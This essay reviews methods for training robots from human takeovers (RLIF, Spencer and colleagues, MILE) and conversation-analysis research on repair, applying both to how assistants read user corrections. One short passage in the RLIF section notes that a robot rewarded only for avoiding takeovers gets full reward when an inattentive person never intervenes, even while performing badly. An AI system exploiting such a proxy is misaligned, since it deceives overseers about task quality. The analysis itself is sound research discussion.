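It's often easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has correctly noticed a problem, but a car that copied the driver would wrongly learn to brake at the last second. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore train a robot on when the person steps in. The robot gets a reward of −1 for the step just before each takeover and 0 for every other step. It then uses reinforcement learning, which finds a policy by trial and error, to maximize the total reward.

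In this approach, an action's value depends partly on what comes after it, so the penalty also affects earlier steps. If each step into the future counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, a state that is sure to lead to a takeover is worth about −0.90 when the takeover is ten steps away and about −0.37 when it is 100 steps away. The car can therefore learn to slow down long before the driver would have braked.

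For RLIF to work, the person must be more likely to take over when the robot is doing badly. In most of Luo and colleagues' simulations, the person stepped in with a probability of about 0.95 if they judged their own action better than the robot's by more than a set margin, and about 0.05 otherwise. The simulated person judged actions with one policy's value function and acted with a different, often much worse policy. Luo and colleagues prove that judging with a separate policy can help. Apart from a term that depends on the margin, their limit on DAgger's shortfall is the shortfall of the person's actions. For RLIF, the limit is the shortfall of either the person's actions or the policy behind their judgement, whichever is smaller.

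On a simulated walking task, with an expert that scored about 20 on a scale where a reference expert scores 100, RLIF reached 103 and human-gated DAgger reached 12. RLIF reached only 19 when takeovers came at random, so the timing of takeovers mattered a great deal. On a hopping task with a similarly weak expert, RLIF still scored 75 with random takeovers, so timing can't explain all of the improvement there. On a real arm, with a human operator stepping in, RLIF inserted a tight-fitting peg every time after six rounds.

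A robot trained this way is rewarded for avoiding takeovers, which is only a proxy for doing the task well. If the person stops paying attention and never takes over, the robot gets the maximum reward even if it does the task badly.

In work first presented in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer and colleagues have the robot learn from the takeover itself, the period before it when the person did not intervene, and the person's actions during it. They assume that the person considers some range of behaviour good enough, takes over as soon as the robot leaves that range, and steers it back. The robot learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The cost must be below a threshold B while the person leaves the robot alone, except in the last few steps before a takeover, when it must be above B. During the takeover, the person's action must have a lower cost than any alternative.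 Spencer and colleagues also prove that the robot can learn from the threshold conditions alone, for example when its only feedback is presses of an emergency stop.

In a test on a small physical model car taking a right turn, the extra information made the driving much smoother but didn't reduce the person's work. Their method needed 311 steps of human control before the car stopped colliding, compared with 223 for human-gated DAgger. Its jerkiness score was 0.0135, compared with 0.0217 for human-gated DAgger and 0.0114 for the human driver.

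The table shows what each method would learn from an invented run of 80 steps, in which the person takes over at step 61 and finishes the task.

| Method | Training data | What the person has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | A label for each of the 80 states | The action in every state |
| Human-gated DAgger | A label for each state from 61 to 80 | When to step in, and every action after that |
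| RLIF | −1 for step 60, 0 for the rest | When to step in |
| Spencer and colleagues, with a 15-step window | Steps 1–45 good enough, 46–60 bad, 61–80 to copy | When to step in, when to stay out, and every action during the takeover |

How far these fixes spread depends on how the robot represents situations. A policy that works from camera images tends to repeat a fix wherever the images look similar. Spencer and colleagues' car scored its options on four features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the sharpness of the turn. A takeover in one corridor could therefore change how it drove near obstacles anywhere, much as a change of weights does in reward learning. The line between a local fix and a general lesson is blurry here, and it depends on the designer's choice of features, not on an estimate of how widely the person meant the correction to apply.

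### Punishment as a comparison with what the person expected

If someone tells a robot "bad", the obvious approach is to treat the word as a low score. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people instead rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. So they model punishment as a choice between the robot's trajectory, ξ_R, and the one the person expected, ξ_E:

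P(punish | r) = exp(β · r(ξ_E)) / [exp(β · r(ξ_E)) + exp(β · r(ξ_R))]

As before, r is the person's reward function and β measures how reliably they choose. Suppose r gives the robot's path 5 points and β is 1. The person punishes the robot with probability 0.88 if they expected a path worth 7 points, and with probability 0.12 if they expected one worth 3. Because people expect less of a clumsy robot, they may praise it for a path they would punish a skilled robot for taking.

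The robot should learn from "bad" that the path the person expected was better than its own. To use that information, it has to know which path the person expected, which it usually can't observe. If it guesses wrong, it will compare its path with one the person never had in mind.

People scold a robot for doing worse than they expected, but they take over because they expect it to do worse than they would. In a takeover, the expected path is therefore what the person corrects, not the standard they judge the robot against.

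### Stepping in because of a forecast

Korkmaz and Bıyık build their method, MILE, around this second kind of expectation. The person steps in if their own action looks better than the one they forecast for the robot, by enough to be worth the trouble:

P(ν = 1 | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

This is a probit model, a standard way of turning a difference in value into the probability of a yes-or-no decision. The values in the table are invented.

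| Symbol | Meaning | In the cup example |
|---|---|---|
| ν | 1 if the person steps in, 0 if they don't | |
| s | The current state | The arm is approaching the laptop |
| a | What the person would do if they took over | Steer the cup round |
| Q(s, a) | The value to the person of taking action a in state s, including what follows | 3 |
| a′ | An action the robot might take next | Straight on (worth 0) or round (worth 3) |
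| π̂ | The person's forecast, which gives a probability to each a′ | 80 per cent straight on, 20 per cent round |
| E[Q(s, a′)] | The average value of the robot's next action under that forecast | 0.6 |
| c | The cost of stepping in | 1 |
| Φ | The cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability | Φ(0) = 0.50, Φ(1) = 0.84 |

This person steps in with probability Φ(3 − 0.6 − 1) = Φ(1.4), or 0.92. If they had thought the arm was 80 per cent likely to go round, the average would be 2.4 and the probability of stepping in would be 0.34. What the arm was really going to do affects this probability only if the person's forecast reflects it.

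The robot doesn't know the person's values, so Korkmaz and Bıyık express them in terms of the person's policy. They assume that the person's own actions are Boltzmann-rational, which means the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. The robot trains two neural networks together, one for the person's policy and one for the person's forecast. Training rewards correct predictions of when the person steps in, so every step without an intervention also counts as evidence. It also rewards copying what the person did during takeovers. After training, the robot discards the forecast network and acts on the policy.

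Ten people supervised a real arm as it fitted an octagonal block into a hole. The model predicted their takeovers better than an ordinary neural network trained on data from earlier rounds, and better than a rule that always predicted the person would not step in. This gives some support to the model as a whole, but it doesn't test the forecast separately. The researchers also set c by hand for each task, so its value doesn't measure how much people mind effort.

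The model is also ambiguous, because it can explain a takeover either by giving the person's action a higher value or by inferring that the person expected the robot to do worse. Korkmaz and Bıyık limit this ambiguity by first training the forecast network on three runs of the robot that they also showed to the participants. They assume that people's forecasts are accurate and leave the effects of wrong forecasts to later work. But treating a correction as a reaction to what the person expected matters most when the forecast is wrong, because that's when a person corrects a robot that was about to do the right thing.

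### Why one push may not be enough

Suppose the arm's plan does take the cup round the laptop, but it turns late and passes only five centimetres from the edge. The person pushes it wider before it turns. There are at least three possible reasons:

- They always want cups further from laptops, as the reward reading would have it.
- They want more room today only, perhaps because the laptop is borrowed. This is the local reading.
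- Five centimetres is fine, but they didn't realise the arm was going to turn. This is the expectation reading.

More than one of these could be true, but it's simplest to treat them as rivals. The probability of a push under each is:

P(push | general preference) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · G))

P(push | one-off reason) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · L))

P(push | wrong forecast) = Φ(Q_own − Q_expected − c)

G is how much better the wider path is by the person's lasting preferences, and L is how much better it is just for today. Both include the effort of pushing. The lines with G and L are the Boltzmann formula with two options, and the third line is the MILE formula. With the invented values β = 1, G = 2, L = 2, Q_own = 3, Q_expected = 0.8 and c = 1, all three probabilities come to 0.88, so if the robot assigned the reasons equal probability before the push, it will still do so afterwards.

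I chose these values to make the probabilities match, but a robot faces the same problem because it doesn't know G, L, c or the forecast. Unless it has other evidence about them, it can usually find values that make a push likely under any of the three.

### What could tell the readings apart

Repeating the situation somewhere new will help identify a one-off reason. Suppose the arm makes the same late turn the next day, at another desk with another laptop. The person with a general preference should push again with probability 0.88. The person with a one-off reason no longer has it, and if the wider path is now 1 point worse for them, the probability falls to 0.27. But someone who still doesn't expect the turn will also push again with probability 0.88. A second push therefore raises the probabilities of the general preference and the wrong forecast to about 43 per cent each, but doesn't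 help tell them apart.

To do that, the robot can change what the person can foresee. On the third day it starts its turn early, where the person can see it, and again passes five centimetres from the laptop. If five centimetres was always fine, the person now values the robot's action as much as their own, and the probability of a push is Φ(3 − 3 − 1), or 0.16.

| Reason for the first push | Push on day one | Push at a new desk, late turn | Push on day three, early turn |
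|---|---|---|---|
| General preference | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| One-off reason | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Wrong forecast | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.16 |

If the person pushes on the second day but not the third, the probability of a wrong forecast rises to 71 per cent. If they push on both days, the probability of a general preference rises to 78 per cent. These calculations assume that each push is independent once we know the reason, and that watching the robot doesn't change the person's forecast. But the person may learn on the first day that the arm turns late, and leave it alone on the second. The robot would then mistake a wrong forecast for a one-off reason.

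Timing is another clue. If the person pushes after the arm has visibly begun to turn, they probably didn't push because they failed to foresee the turn. An earlier push fits all three reasons. However, the robot needs to know how long people take to react, and what they are reacting to. RLIF puts its penalty on the last step before a takeover, while Spencer and colleagues blame the last 15 steps in their car experiments. Teegavarapu and colleagues propose a different rule, in which people are more likely to step in when

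V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ

V(s_t) is the value of the current state, V(s_{t−k}) is its value k steps ago, and δ is a threshold for acceptable progress. If people do work this way, the last action before a takeover may not be the one that caused it. MILE can't represent this, because it predicts takeovers from the current state alone. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a person who waits for the robot to make a recoverable mistake before taking control.

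Silence is informative if stepping in would have been easy. In the invented example, a person who wrongly expects trouble leaves the robot alone 12 per cent of the time when c is 1. This rises to 79 per cent when c is 3, perhaps because the person is across the room, so treating that silence as approval would be a mistake. Human-gated DAgger avoids this mistake by ignoring silence, but it also learns nothing when someone standing beside the arm watches it pass the laptop and doesn't intervene.

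The robot could also ask why the person pushed it. Jeon and colleagues suggest choosing which kind of feedback to request by how much it should reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward function, and the same calculation works for the reason behind a push. With three equally likely reasons, the robot starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Repeating the late turn at a new desk would remove 0.28 bits on average. Asking "was that too close, was it just for today, or did you think I wasn't going to turn?" would remove 0.66 bits, even if people gave the wrong answer one time in five. Jeon and colleagues note that the calculation can also account for the person's time, which matters because a robot that asked after every push would soon become tiresome.

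## How people in conversation signal that something needs fixing

People talking to each other also have to work out what an objection is about, and they usually manage it in a few words. Someone who types "no, shorter" to an assistant learned to object by talking to other people, so it helps to look first at how people object to each other. Conversation analysts have studied this since the 1960s.

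### Recordings and single cases

Conversation analysts record everyday talk and transcribe it, marking where a speaker cuts off a word, stretches a sound or overlaps with someone else, and timing silences in tenths of a second. They go through an exchange line by line to see how each person responds to what came before, then collect similar cases, sometimes hundreds, and look for what they have in common.

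Albert and de Ruiter (2018), in *Repair*, explain that analysts rely on what the speakers themselves could see and hear. Analysts don't make claims about motives unless the speakers mention them. A recording can show that someone paused before replying, but usually not why. The method is good at identifying what people do and how others interpret it, but less good at showing how common something is, because analysts traditionally avoided counting. Some later studies do count.

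The field's main paper on this subject is *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* by Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977). They prefer the word "repair" to "correction" because much of what speakers fix isn't wrong. One speaker starts to say "the bell rang", stops, and says "the doorbell rang", though "bell" would have been fine. Another searches for a name she has forgotten, so there is nothing to replace. Errors can also go unrepaired, as when a saleswoman describes a perfume as "the newest fragrances" and her customer says "uh huh". They call whatever a repair addresses the trouble source, and conclude that anything a person says could become one. An early outline by Sacks and Schegloff, *The Local Repair System in Conversation* (2025, written in about 1971), treats errors as only a possible subset of what people repair.

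An objection to an assistant's reply doesn't prove that the reply contained a mistake. A contract summary, for example, may be accurate but too long. The problem can even be manners. Albert and de Ruiter discuss a recording in which a mother grants her child's request only after the child repeats it with "please".

### Who starts a repair and who finishes it

Schegloff and colleagues separate starting a repair from completing it, because different people may do the two jobs. All the examples in the table come from their recordings. "Speaker" means the person whose words caused the trouble.

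| Who points out the trouble | Who fixes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | "This year, I mean this quarter" |
| Listener | Speaker | Dan says that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan changes his answer to "Well he was" |
| Speaker | Listener | A speaker can't remember Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan Watts" |
| Listener | Listener | A speaker says some people were "playing around", and the listener changes it to "fooling around" |

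"No, shorter" belongs in the second row because the user points out the trouble and leaves the assistant to fix it. Pushing a robot's arm around a laptop belongs in the fourth because the person also makes the change. Sometimes the repair fails and nobody fixes the trouble.

A repair can start in four places. Speakers can interrupt themselves or add something in the brief gap after they finish. The listener can start a repair in the next turn. If the listener doesn't, the speaker can start one in the turn after that, and can also address any misunderstanding the listener's reply has revealed. Almost all repairs start within these three turns.

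People correct themselves far more often than they correct each other. Schegloff and colleagues call this the preference for self-correction, where "preference" describes how turns in conversation are organised, not what speakers want. Speakers get the first two chances to repair their own words, and when they take one, they usually succeed before anyone else talks. When listeners step in, they mostly point out the trouble and let the speaker fix it. This turn organisation would produce mostly self-corrections even if nobody cared about being polite.

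### Asking instead of correcting

In one exchange in the 1977 paper, a listener leaves the fix to the speaker. Ken says that someone "likes that waider over there" ("waider" is the transcriber's spelling of how Ken said "waiter"). Al lets him finish the sentence, then says "Wait-er?", repeating the word he objects to without offering a better one. Ken says "Waitress, sorry", and Al tells him that's better.

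The last line shows that Al had a good idea of what Ken should have said and asked his question to give Ken the chance to say it. If the recording had stopped after "Wait-er?", we couldn't have told whether Al was really asking for information.

Schegloff and colleagues explain that outright corrections are rare because a listener who understands well enough to correct the speaker could also reply, and usually does that instead. A correction takes the place of that reply, so listeners often soften it into a guess, a question or a joke. When Ben tells his friends to listen to the pigeons, Bill says "Quail, I think." When Lori says that single beds are "thin", Ellen asks whether she means narrow, and Lori agrees.

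The 1977 paper also reports that listeners often wait a moment before pointing out a problem, which gives the speaker another chance to fix it. Kendrick (2015), in *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, measured these gaps in more than nine hours of English conversation between friends and family. Listeners most often started a repair after about 700 milliseconds, whereas answers to yes-or-no questions most often came after about 300.

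The delay is real, but Kendrick found several possible reasons for it. Some listeners seem to still be working out what they heard. One says "Huh?" and then answers the question before the speaker has finished repeating it. Others raise their eyebrows or turn towards the speaker, which is sometimes enough to prompt a repair without the listener saying anything.

Outright corrections don't fit the pattern of delay. Kendrick found only 14 among 222 repairs started by listeners, and the 12 that came directly after the trouble mostly followed a gap of 200 to 300 milliseconds. Nine of the 14 were about names or numbers, and three were about mispronounced or confused words. Twelve cases are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that people don't hesitate much before correcting each other, which casts some doubt on the 1977 view that people treat outright correction as something to delay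 or soften.

### From "huh?" to a candidate understanding

Listeners can point out trouble in several ways, which Schegloff and colleagues order by how precisely each one locates the trouble. The table also shows how often each form occurred in the 171 cases where Kendrick's listeners responded directly to the trouble.

| Form | Example | What it tells the speaker | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
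| Open | "Huh?" or "What?" | There was trouble somewhere in what you just said | 31.0% |
| Question word | "Who?" | The trouble is with a person you mentioned | 6.4% |
| Repeat with a question word | "All the what?" | The trouble is with the word after "all the" | 11.1% |
| Repeat | "One ten?" | The trouble is with this time | 17.0% |
| Candidate understanding | "Pam's mother?" | This is who I think you meant | 24.6% |

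The remaining cases were outright corrections and a few other forms.

Listeners sometimes abandon a vague request for clarification halfway through and switch to a more precise one. They also become more precise if the first attempt doesn't work. In one of the 1977 recordings, a speaker says that a cousin "teaches there". The listener asks "Where", then "Columbia?", and then whether the speaker means Manhattan. The last guess is wrong, but it reveals the misunderstanding, and the speaker's answer clears it up. A wrong guess can help more than "huh?" because it shows the speaker what the listener has understood so far.

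People also use these signals for other purposes. In *Other-initiated repair in English*, Kendrick (2015) collected 227 cases and found that a substantial proportion also served as jokes, teases, expressions of surprise or the first step towards a disagreement. In some, the listener wasn't trying to repair anything. Suppose an assistant proposes deleting some old files and the user replies "Delete them?" The user may not have understood, or may be about to refuse. If the assistant only repeats the proposal more clearly, it could miss an objection.

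### The same system in twelve languages

Most of this early research was on English, so *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compared repairs started by listeners in 12 languages from eight families. The languages included Mandarin, Russian, Siwu in Ghana, Yélî Dnye in Island Melanesia and Argentine Sign Language. It found 2,053 such repairs in 48.5 hours of video, or about one every 1.4 minutes. The rate varied somewhat, with one every 2.5 minutes in Kendrick's English recordings.

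Three basic types made up 92 per cent of cases on average, and all 12 languages had them:

- An open request, such as "Huh?", leaves the speaker to find the trouble.
- A restricted request, such as "Who?", asks about one part of what the speaker said.
- A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", gives the listener's understanding and asks the speaker to confirm it.

Dingemanse and colleagues found that people tend to use the most specific type of repair request they can. An open request such as "Huh?" takes the least effort for the listener but leaves most of the work to the speaker. The estimated probability that a listener would choose an open request was 39 per cent in ordinary conditions, 78 per cent when there was noise, and 76 per cent when people were talking over each other or the listener was busy with something else. With all three problems at once, it was close to 100 per cent.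 When a first attempt at repair had failed, the probability that the next one would be open fell to between 17 and 20 per cent.

More specific requests for clarification take more effort from the listener and less from the speaker. On average, the listener's question and the speaker's answer together were no longer than the turn they repaired, so repairs took little effort.

The form of the question is informative. If someone says "what?" to a voice assistant while a kettle is boiling, the assistant should probably repeat its answer. If they ask "the what?" in a quiet room, repeating the whole answer would waste their time, because they have shown which word they need. An assistant that treated both questions as complaints about its answer would learn something false from the first one.

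The similarity across unrelated languages is strong evidence that the system isn't peculiar to English. But Dingemanse and colleagues recorded only informal conversation among family and friends, so their results are a weaker guide to talk between strangers or at work. Their results also can't show how people talk to machines.

### Children, learners and machines

Outright correction is rare, but Schegloff and colleagues note that adults, and parents in particular, seem to correct children more freely than they correct other adults. They suggest this may also apply to anyone still learning to do something, whatever their age. They see such correction as a temporary way to deal with people who can't yet monitor and correct themselves, and they think it gives way to self-correction as those people learn. They warn that these remarks are based on passing observation and limited recorded material.

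Children don't always correct each other outright, though. In a game of tag from the same paper, Steven counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan waits until he has finished and then repeats the wrong part as a question. When Steven repeats his mistake, Nancy asks only "Eleven?", and he gets it right. Both girls knew the correct number and could have said it.

People might treat a machine as a learner and correct it bluntly, without hedging or delay, as in "No, shorter." There seems to be little reason to spare an assistant's feelings. But they might also decide that a machine isn't worth the trouble and repair fewer problems in the conversation.

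*Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents* (Corti and Gillespie, 2016) provides some evidence for the second possibility. All participants talked to the chatbot Cleverbot, but some read its replies on a screen while others heard a person speak them aloud. The researchers also told some participants beforehand that a machine was producing the words. People were less likely to start a repair when they read the replies on a screen, and also less likely when they knew the words came from a machine. Cleverbot was far less capable than current assistants, so participants may have had less reason to expect that a repair would help. The study also measured whether people started repairs but not how bluntly they did so, so people could correct machines less often than they correct each other and still be more direct when they do.

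In a written chat, people can't see each other's facial expressions, and a long pause may only mean that the user stepped away. Repairs may also go unfinished. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) found that people on that forum often start repairs, but that the other party commonly never completes them. People may write to an assistant more as they write online than as they speak with friends.

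How people signal trouble to an assistant also depends on how it can respond. In 2025, *Mm, Wat?* described conversational systems that could ask users to repeat themselves, or handle a user who said "no, I mean...", but struggled to notice when users signalled trouble with something the system had said. Someone who asked such a system "the what?" and got no useful answer would have had good reason to stop asking. Assistants have improved quickly since then, but users' habits may change more slowly.

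### Silence and hedges

For a system that learns from corrections, silence is weak evidence of approval. Albert and de Ruiter explain that people in conversation treat the absence of any sign of misunderstanding as good enough to carry on. This makes conversation efficient, but it is a lower standard than correctness. A listener may also have misunderstood without realising it. *Understanding Is a Process* (2022) distinguishes this from cases where listeners know they haven't understood, which they usually show by trying to fix the problem.

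Listeners can also let an error pass even when they know enough to spot it. In Jefferson (2007), *Preliminary notes on abdicated other-correction*, Claire tells Sara that Sara has a class on "Tuesdays and Wednesdays and Friday". It should have been Thursday, and Sara knows her own timetable, but she says "Mm hm". Claire then corrects herself, and Sara gives the same "Mm hm". In another call, Edgar's mother says a gardener they share should work twice a week for each of them when she means twice a month, and Edgar starts to answer as if nothing were wrong.

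Jefferson suggests that such listeners may have stopped paying close attention. Some may also think the error doesn't matter because they know what the speaker meant. Jefferson once said that someone looked like Prince Andrew, and learned days later that the resemblance was to Prince Charles. Asked why they hadn't said so, the listener replied, "I knew what you meant". Jefferson reports this exchange from memory, not from a recording, and the whole collection is small. Edgar's mother and Claire also corrected themselves almost at once, so we can't know whether Edgar or Sara would have spoken up a moment later. These cases show that "mm hm" can follow an error the listener was able to notice, but not how often this happens.

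As with a robot that nobody stops, silence is stronger evidence that nothing is wrong when the person would probably have objected to a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of an assistant's summaries contain an error, and a user objects to 5 per cent of the good ones. If the user also objects to 30 per cent of the bad ones, silence lowers the probability of an error from 20 per cent to about 16 per cent. If the user objects to 90 per cent of the bad ones, silence lowers it to about 3 per cent. Before treating silence as approval, a designer therefore needs to know how often people let errors pass.

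Second, a hedge need not mean doubt. Al phrased his objection to "waiter" as a question even though he could recognise the right answer. Albert and de Ruiter describe a couple discussing dinner, in which Anne presents a plan as nearly settled. Stuart says what he thinks she means, without objecting. She confirms it, and he repeats her "yes" as a question. She starts to explain the plan further and eventually offers to cook something instead. An assistant that treated Stuart's first question only as a request for confirmation would have missed the beginning of a change of plan.

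But some hedges do express doubt. After Bill said "Quail, I think", Ben listened again and decided it was a pigeon. So if a user asks an assistant, "Shouldn't the notice period be 60 days?", the question mark doesn't show how sure they are. They may have the contract open in front of them or be half-remembering a different one. The assistant can check the contract before changing the summary, and if that doesn't settle it, ask where the 60 days came from.

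## How spoken corrections show what is wrong and how far the fix reaches

People can help identify a problem by asking a precise question rather than a vague "huh?". When they object, which words they repeat or stress, and what they suggest instead also help narrow it down.

### Finding the trouble

The timing of a correction helps show what it refers to. A bare "what?" usually refers to the last complete phrase or sentence, not to everything the speaker has just said, so the listener has to ask quickly. Kendrick (2015), in *Other-initiated repair in English*, found that about nine in ten of these open requests came directly after the trouble. A listener who waits has to name the problem, as in "Who's Phillips?" Questions of this kind came directly after the trouble in only two cases out of nine.

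Tone of voice narrows down the problem further. "Who?" with a rising tone usually means that the listener missed a name or didn't recognise it, while a falling tone usually means they heard "he" but don't know who "he" is. A typed "who?" has no tone, so an assistant has to guess from the context. The choice of question word also helps show what is wrong. One of Kendrick's speakers asks "Which wall" because he can see more than one, while another asks "What one on the bridge" because she can't place the photograph at all.

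Repeating the surrounding words helps isolate the one that is wrong. *Practices and Actions* (Schegloff, 1997) includes an emergency call in which a woman gives her address as "One six nine South Hampton Road". The police officer checks, "Four six nine South Hampton?" She says it again with the right first digit. The rest of the officer's version matches hers, so the mistake is easy to find. A person who corrects a robot by pushing its arm rarely changes only the part that was wrong.

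Knowing where the trouble is doesn't always reveal what kind it is. In one of Kendrick's recordings, Liz mentions "those little Kubota things" and Charlotte says "Kubota?" Charlotte may have misheard the word or never come across it. Liz answers "Yeah, it's a brand," which covers both possibilities by confirming the word and explaining it.

In a family dinner from Schegloff's collection, a girl misunderstands what her mother is asking. The girl says, "May I please have some more?" Her mother replies, "Some more what", which points precisely to the missing word. The girl thinks for three seconds and says "Please". She has taken the question as a reminder to be polite, even though she had already said "please". A guest then asks her what she wants, and they eventually establish that it's a chicken wing.

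"No, shorter" is similarly ambiguous. The assistant learns that the summary is too long, but not whether it has too many points or too many words about each one.

### Correcting openly or in passing

Stress can show which part of a word is wrong. One of Kendrick's speakers, Ben, says that a woman is on "the Butterworth diet". James says "Butterfield", stressing the last syllable, so Ben can tell that "Butter" was right and "worth" was wrong. James's voice also falls at the end, which makes the correction a statement rather than a guess. After almost a second, Ben repeats "Butterfield".

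Jefferson (1987), in *On exposed and embedded correction in conversation*, would call this an exposed correction, because the talk stops while people deal with the error. In an embedded correction, someone uses the replacement in the next turn and the conversation continues. Albert and de Ruiter retell one of her examples, in which a customer in a shop uses the word "wales" while describing what they want. The salesman uses "threads" in his reply without commenting on the change, and the customer then says "threads" too.

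Stopping the talk to make a correction leaves room for apologies and explanations, such as the "sorry" that came with "waitress" in the earlier example. But Albert and de Ruiter point out that people who stop to announce a misunderstanding may appear to be starting an argument. An embedded correction avoids the embarrassment but is much harder to detect. The salesman never said that "wales" was wrong, so he may have been correcting the customer or just using his usual word.

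The same thing could happen when an assistant writes about an "exit clause" and the user's next message calls it the "termination clause". Software that looks for words like "no" and "wrong" would learn nothing from that message, but if it treated every change of wording as a correction, it would learn a great deal that the user never meant to teach. A reasonable compromise is to do as the customer did and adopt the other person's word for the rest of the conversation, without drawing any further conclusion.

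### "No, I don't mean X, I mean Y"

Sometimes a listener misunderstands a remark without noticing, and their reply reveals the misunderstanding. The original speaker can then correct them. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, calls this third-position repair because the repair comes third, after the misunderstood remark and the reply.

In one recording, Annie, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters, asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He says "Most of 'em" and starts pointing them out. Annie says, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads." He says "Oh!", pauses for eight seconds, and begins again with Broadway.

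Schegloff identifies four components, which almost always come in the order shown here. Speakers often leave some of them out, as Annie did.

| Component | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Breaks off the current line of talk | "No" or "Oh" |
| Acceptance | Accepts an apology or excuse from someone who wrongly heard a complaint | Jim apologises to Bonnie, who wasn't blaming him, and she says "that's okay" |
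| Rejection | Rules out what the listener understood | "I don't mean on the shelters" |
| Repair | Gives the intended meaning | "I mean on the roads" |

A speaker who starts a correction with "no" may be fixing their own earlier words, even though the "no" looks like disagreement with the reply. If a user asks for a summary of a contract and then writes "no, I meant the other contract", they haven't said that the summary was bad, only that it covered the wrong contract.

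Speakers omit acceptance more often than any other component, because it is useful only when the listener has heard a complaint. In a rejection, they usually name the misunderstanding, but they can also just say "I don't mean that".

Schegloff found that people seldom make the repair by saying the same thing again more clearly. More often they contrast the two meanings, as Annie did, or reword what they said. They may also give specific examples or explain themselves. A radio host asks a caller who is frightened of driving over bridges what she is afraid of, and she says she doesn't know. The host rewords the question as "What kind of fear is it?" and then suggests some answers, such as driving off the edge. This gives the caller a second chance to reply, and she chooses driving off the edge.

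The order of the components seems to matter to speakers. Some start on the repair, break off in the middle of "I mean", insert an earlier component, and begin the repair again. When speakers change the order, they usually have a reason. For example, Kathy teases her dinner guests about getting dressed up, and Reuben, who has come in his work suit, asks, "Don't you recognise my uniform?" She answers, "Yes. No, I meant Frieda". If she had started with "no", he would have heard it as the answer to his question.

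### What the speaker thinks the listener thought

A third-position repair corrects the listener's understanding. Annie wanted to know about roads both before and after the engineer answered, but his answer changed her idea of how he had taken the question. To say "I don't mean on the shelters", she had to notice that he had misunderstood and work out what he thought she meant. Her words are therefore direct evidence of her model of him. A push gives no comparable evidence, because the robot has to infer from it what the person expected.

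This makes third-position repair a clear case for something like the expectation reading. An assistant that hears "I don't mean the shelters" should change how it interprets that question, but it has no reason to conclude that the user dislikes hearing about shelters. The user's model of the assistant can also be wrong, since the assistant may have understood the request but retrieved the wrong file.

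Schegloff found it striking how often speakers can work out what went wrong, given how committed they might be to their own meaning. When they can't, they have to ask. In one call to a radio show, a man whose driving licence is suspended tells the host that he works in a driving school. The host assumes he is an instructor and later asks what he does at the school. The caller can't see why anyone would ask that, so he says "Excuse me?" The host repeats the question, which doesn't help. The caller then asks the host what he means, and the host answers "you work at a driving school, right?" The caller now explains that he isn't an instructor yet.

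Listeners can also discover their own mistake one step later, in fourth position. A civil defence director phones a truck-yard manager called Phil, but the manager's son, also called Phil, answers. The director greets him as "Phil" and asks about requests for trucks, and the son replies, "Oh, you want my daddy." Schegloff had only a handful of such cases, since most misunderstandings are noticed earlier.

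If nobody notices a misunderstanding, each person may decide that the other is ignorant or rude. In a call from the late 1960s, a host and a caller discuss both Vietnam and Korea, and both keep saying "there". The caller says that American troops are there for the United Nations. He means Korea, but the host thinks he means Vietnam, and they end up almost shouting. The host tells the caller to check his facts. The caller does, and calls back later with a page number from the *World Almanac*. They find the misunderstanding within a few turns, and the host apologises.

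Both men had taken a misunderstanding for a disagreement about facts. An assistant could make the same mistake when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. For example, it could keep revising a summary when it and the user mean different documents by "the agreement."

### When a repair form does another job

So far, the form of an objection has been a fairly good guide to its purpose, but it is less reliable when people use repair forms for something else, such as joking or leading up to a disagreement. Kendrick started with 278 possible cases of repair and excluded 51, mainly by looking at how the other person responded. If that person repeated, confirmed or clarified what they had said, the case stayed in, even if the question also served another purpose.

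A surprised reply sometimes also checks understanding. Kelly says that her brother is "doing Paris to London" this year, and Heather asks "Cycling?" in a surprised voice. Her question both shows surprise and checks that she has understood, and Kelly confirms it. In another recording, Hanna says that a friend wants to finish his degree within two years, and Molly responds with a loud, high-pitched "WHAT". Hanna can tell that Molly heard her, so she only nods and doesn't repeat herself.

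A question can also come just before a disagreement. When Ben leaves the room, James says it was much easier with him. Kerry says "What" and James repeats himself, adding "in here". Kerry replies, "Yeah but he just breaks out into song." Perhaps she hadn't heard, or perhaps she was giving James a chance to reconsider. People sometimes take that chance. When Heather asks "A week till what", Kelly explains that she means the end of term, then adds "isn't it" and changes the week to ten days.

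Sometimes the listener clearly isn't trying to repair anything. When Kelly asks Heather to come and work on campus on Saturday, Heather says "What, on Saturday?" Instead of confirming the day, Kelly says "I think you should", because she has recognised that Heather is about to turn her down.

Schegloff started with familiar repair forms from a collection of about 1,350 candidates and asked what else people do with them. "What do you mean?" may be a request for an explanation. It may also be a challenge, as when Agnes says that a skin treatment isn't therapeutic and Clara replies, "What do you mean, doctors use it". A person asking for an explanation usually repeats some of the other speaker's words after "mean", while a challenger gives a reason for objecting.

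Repeats are harder to interpret. A mother suggests that her daughter Virginia save up her allowance for a dress, and Virginia says, "Allowance? I only get five dollars a week." She uses the repeat to pick out the part of the suggestion she is about to reject. But people also repeat a word before agreeing. When a woman who works in a shop is asked to look out for Rosicrucian books, she says, "Rosicrucian? I'll keep an eye peeled." A repeat with a falling tone often just acknowledges what the other person said.

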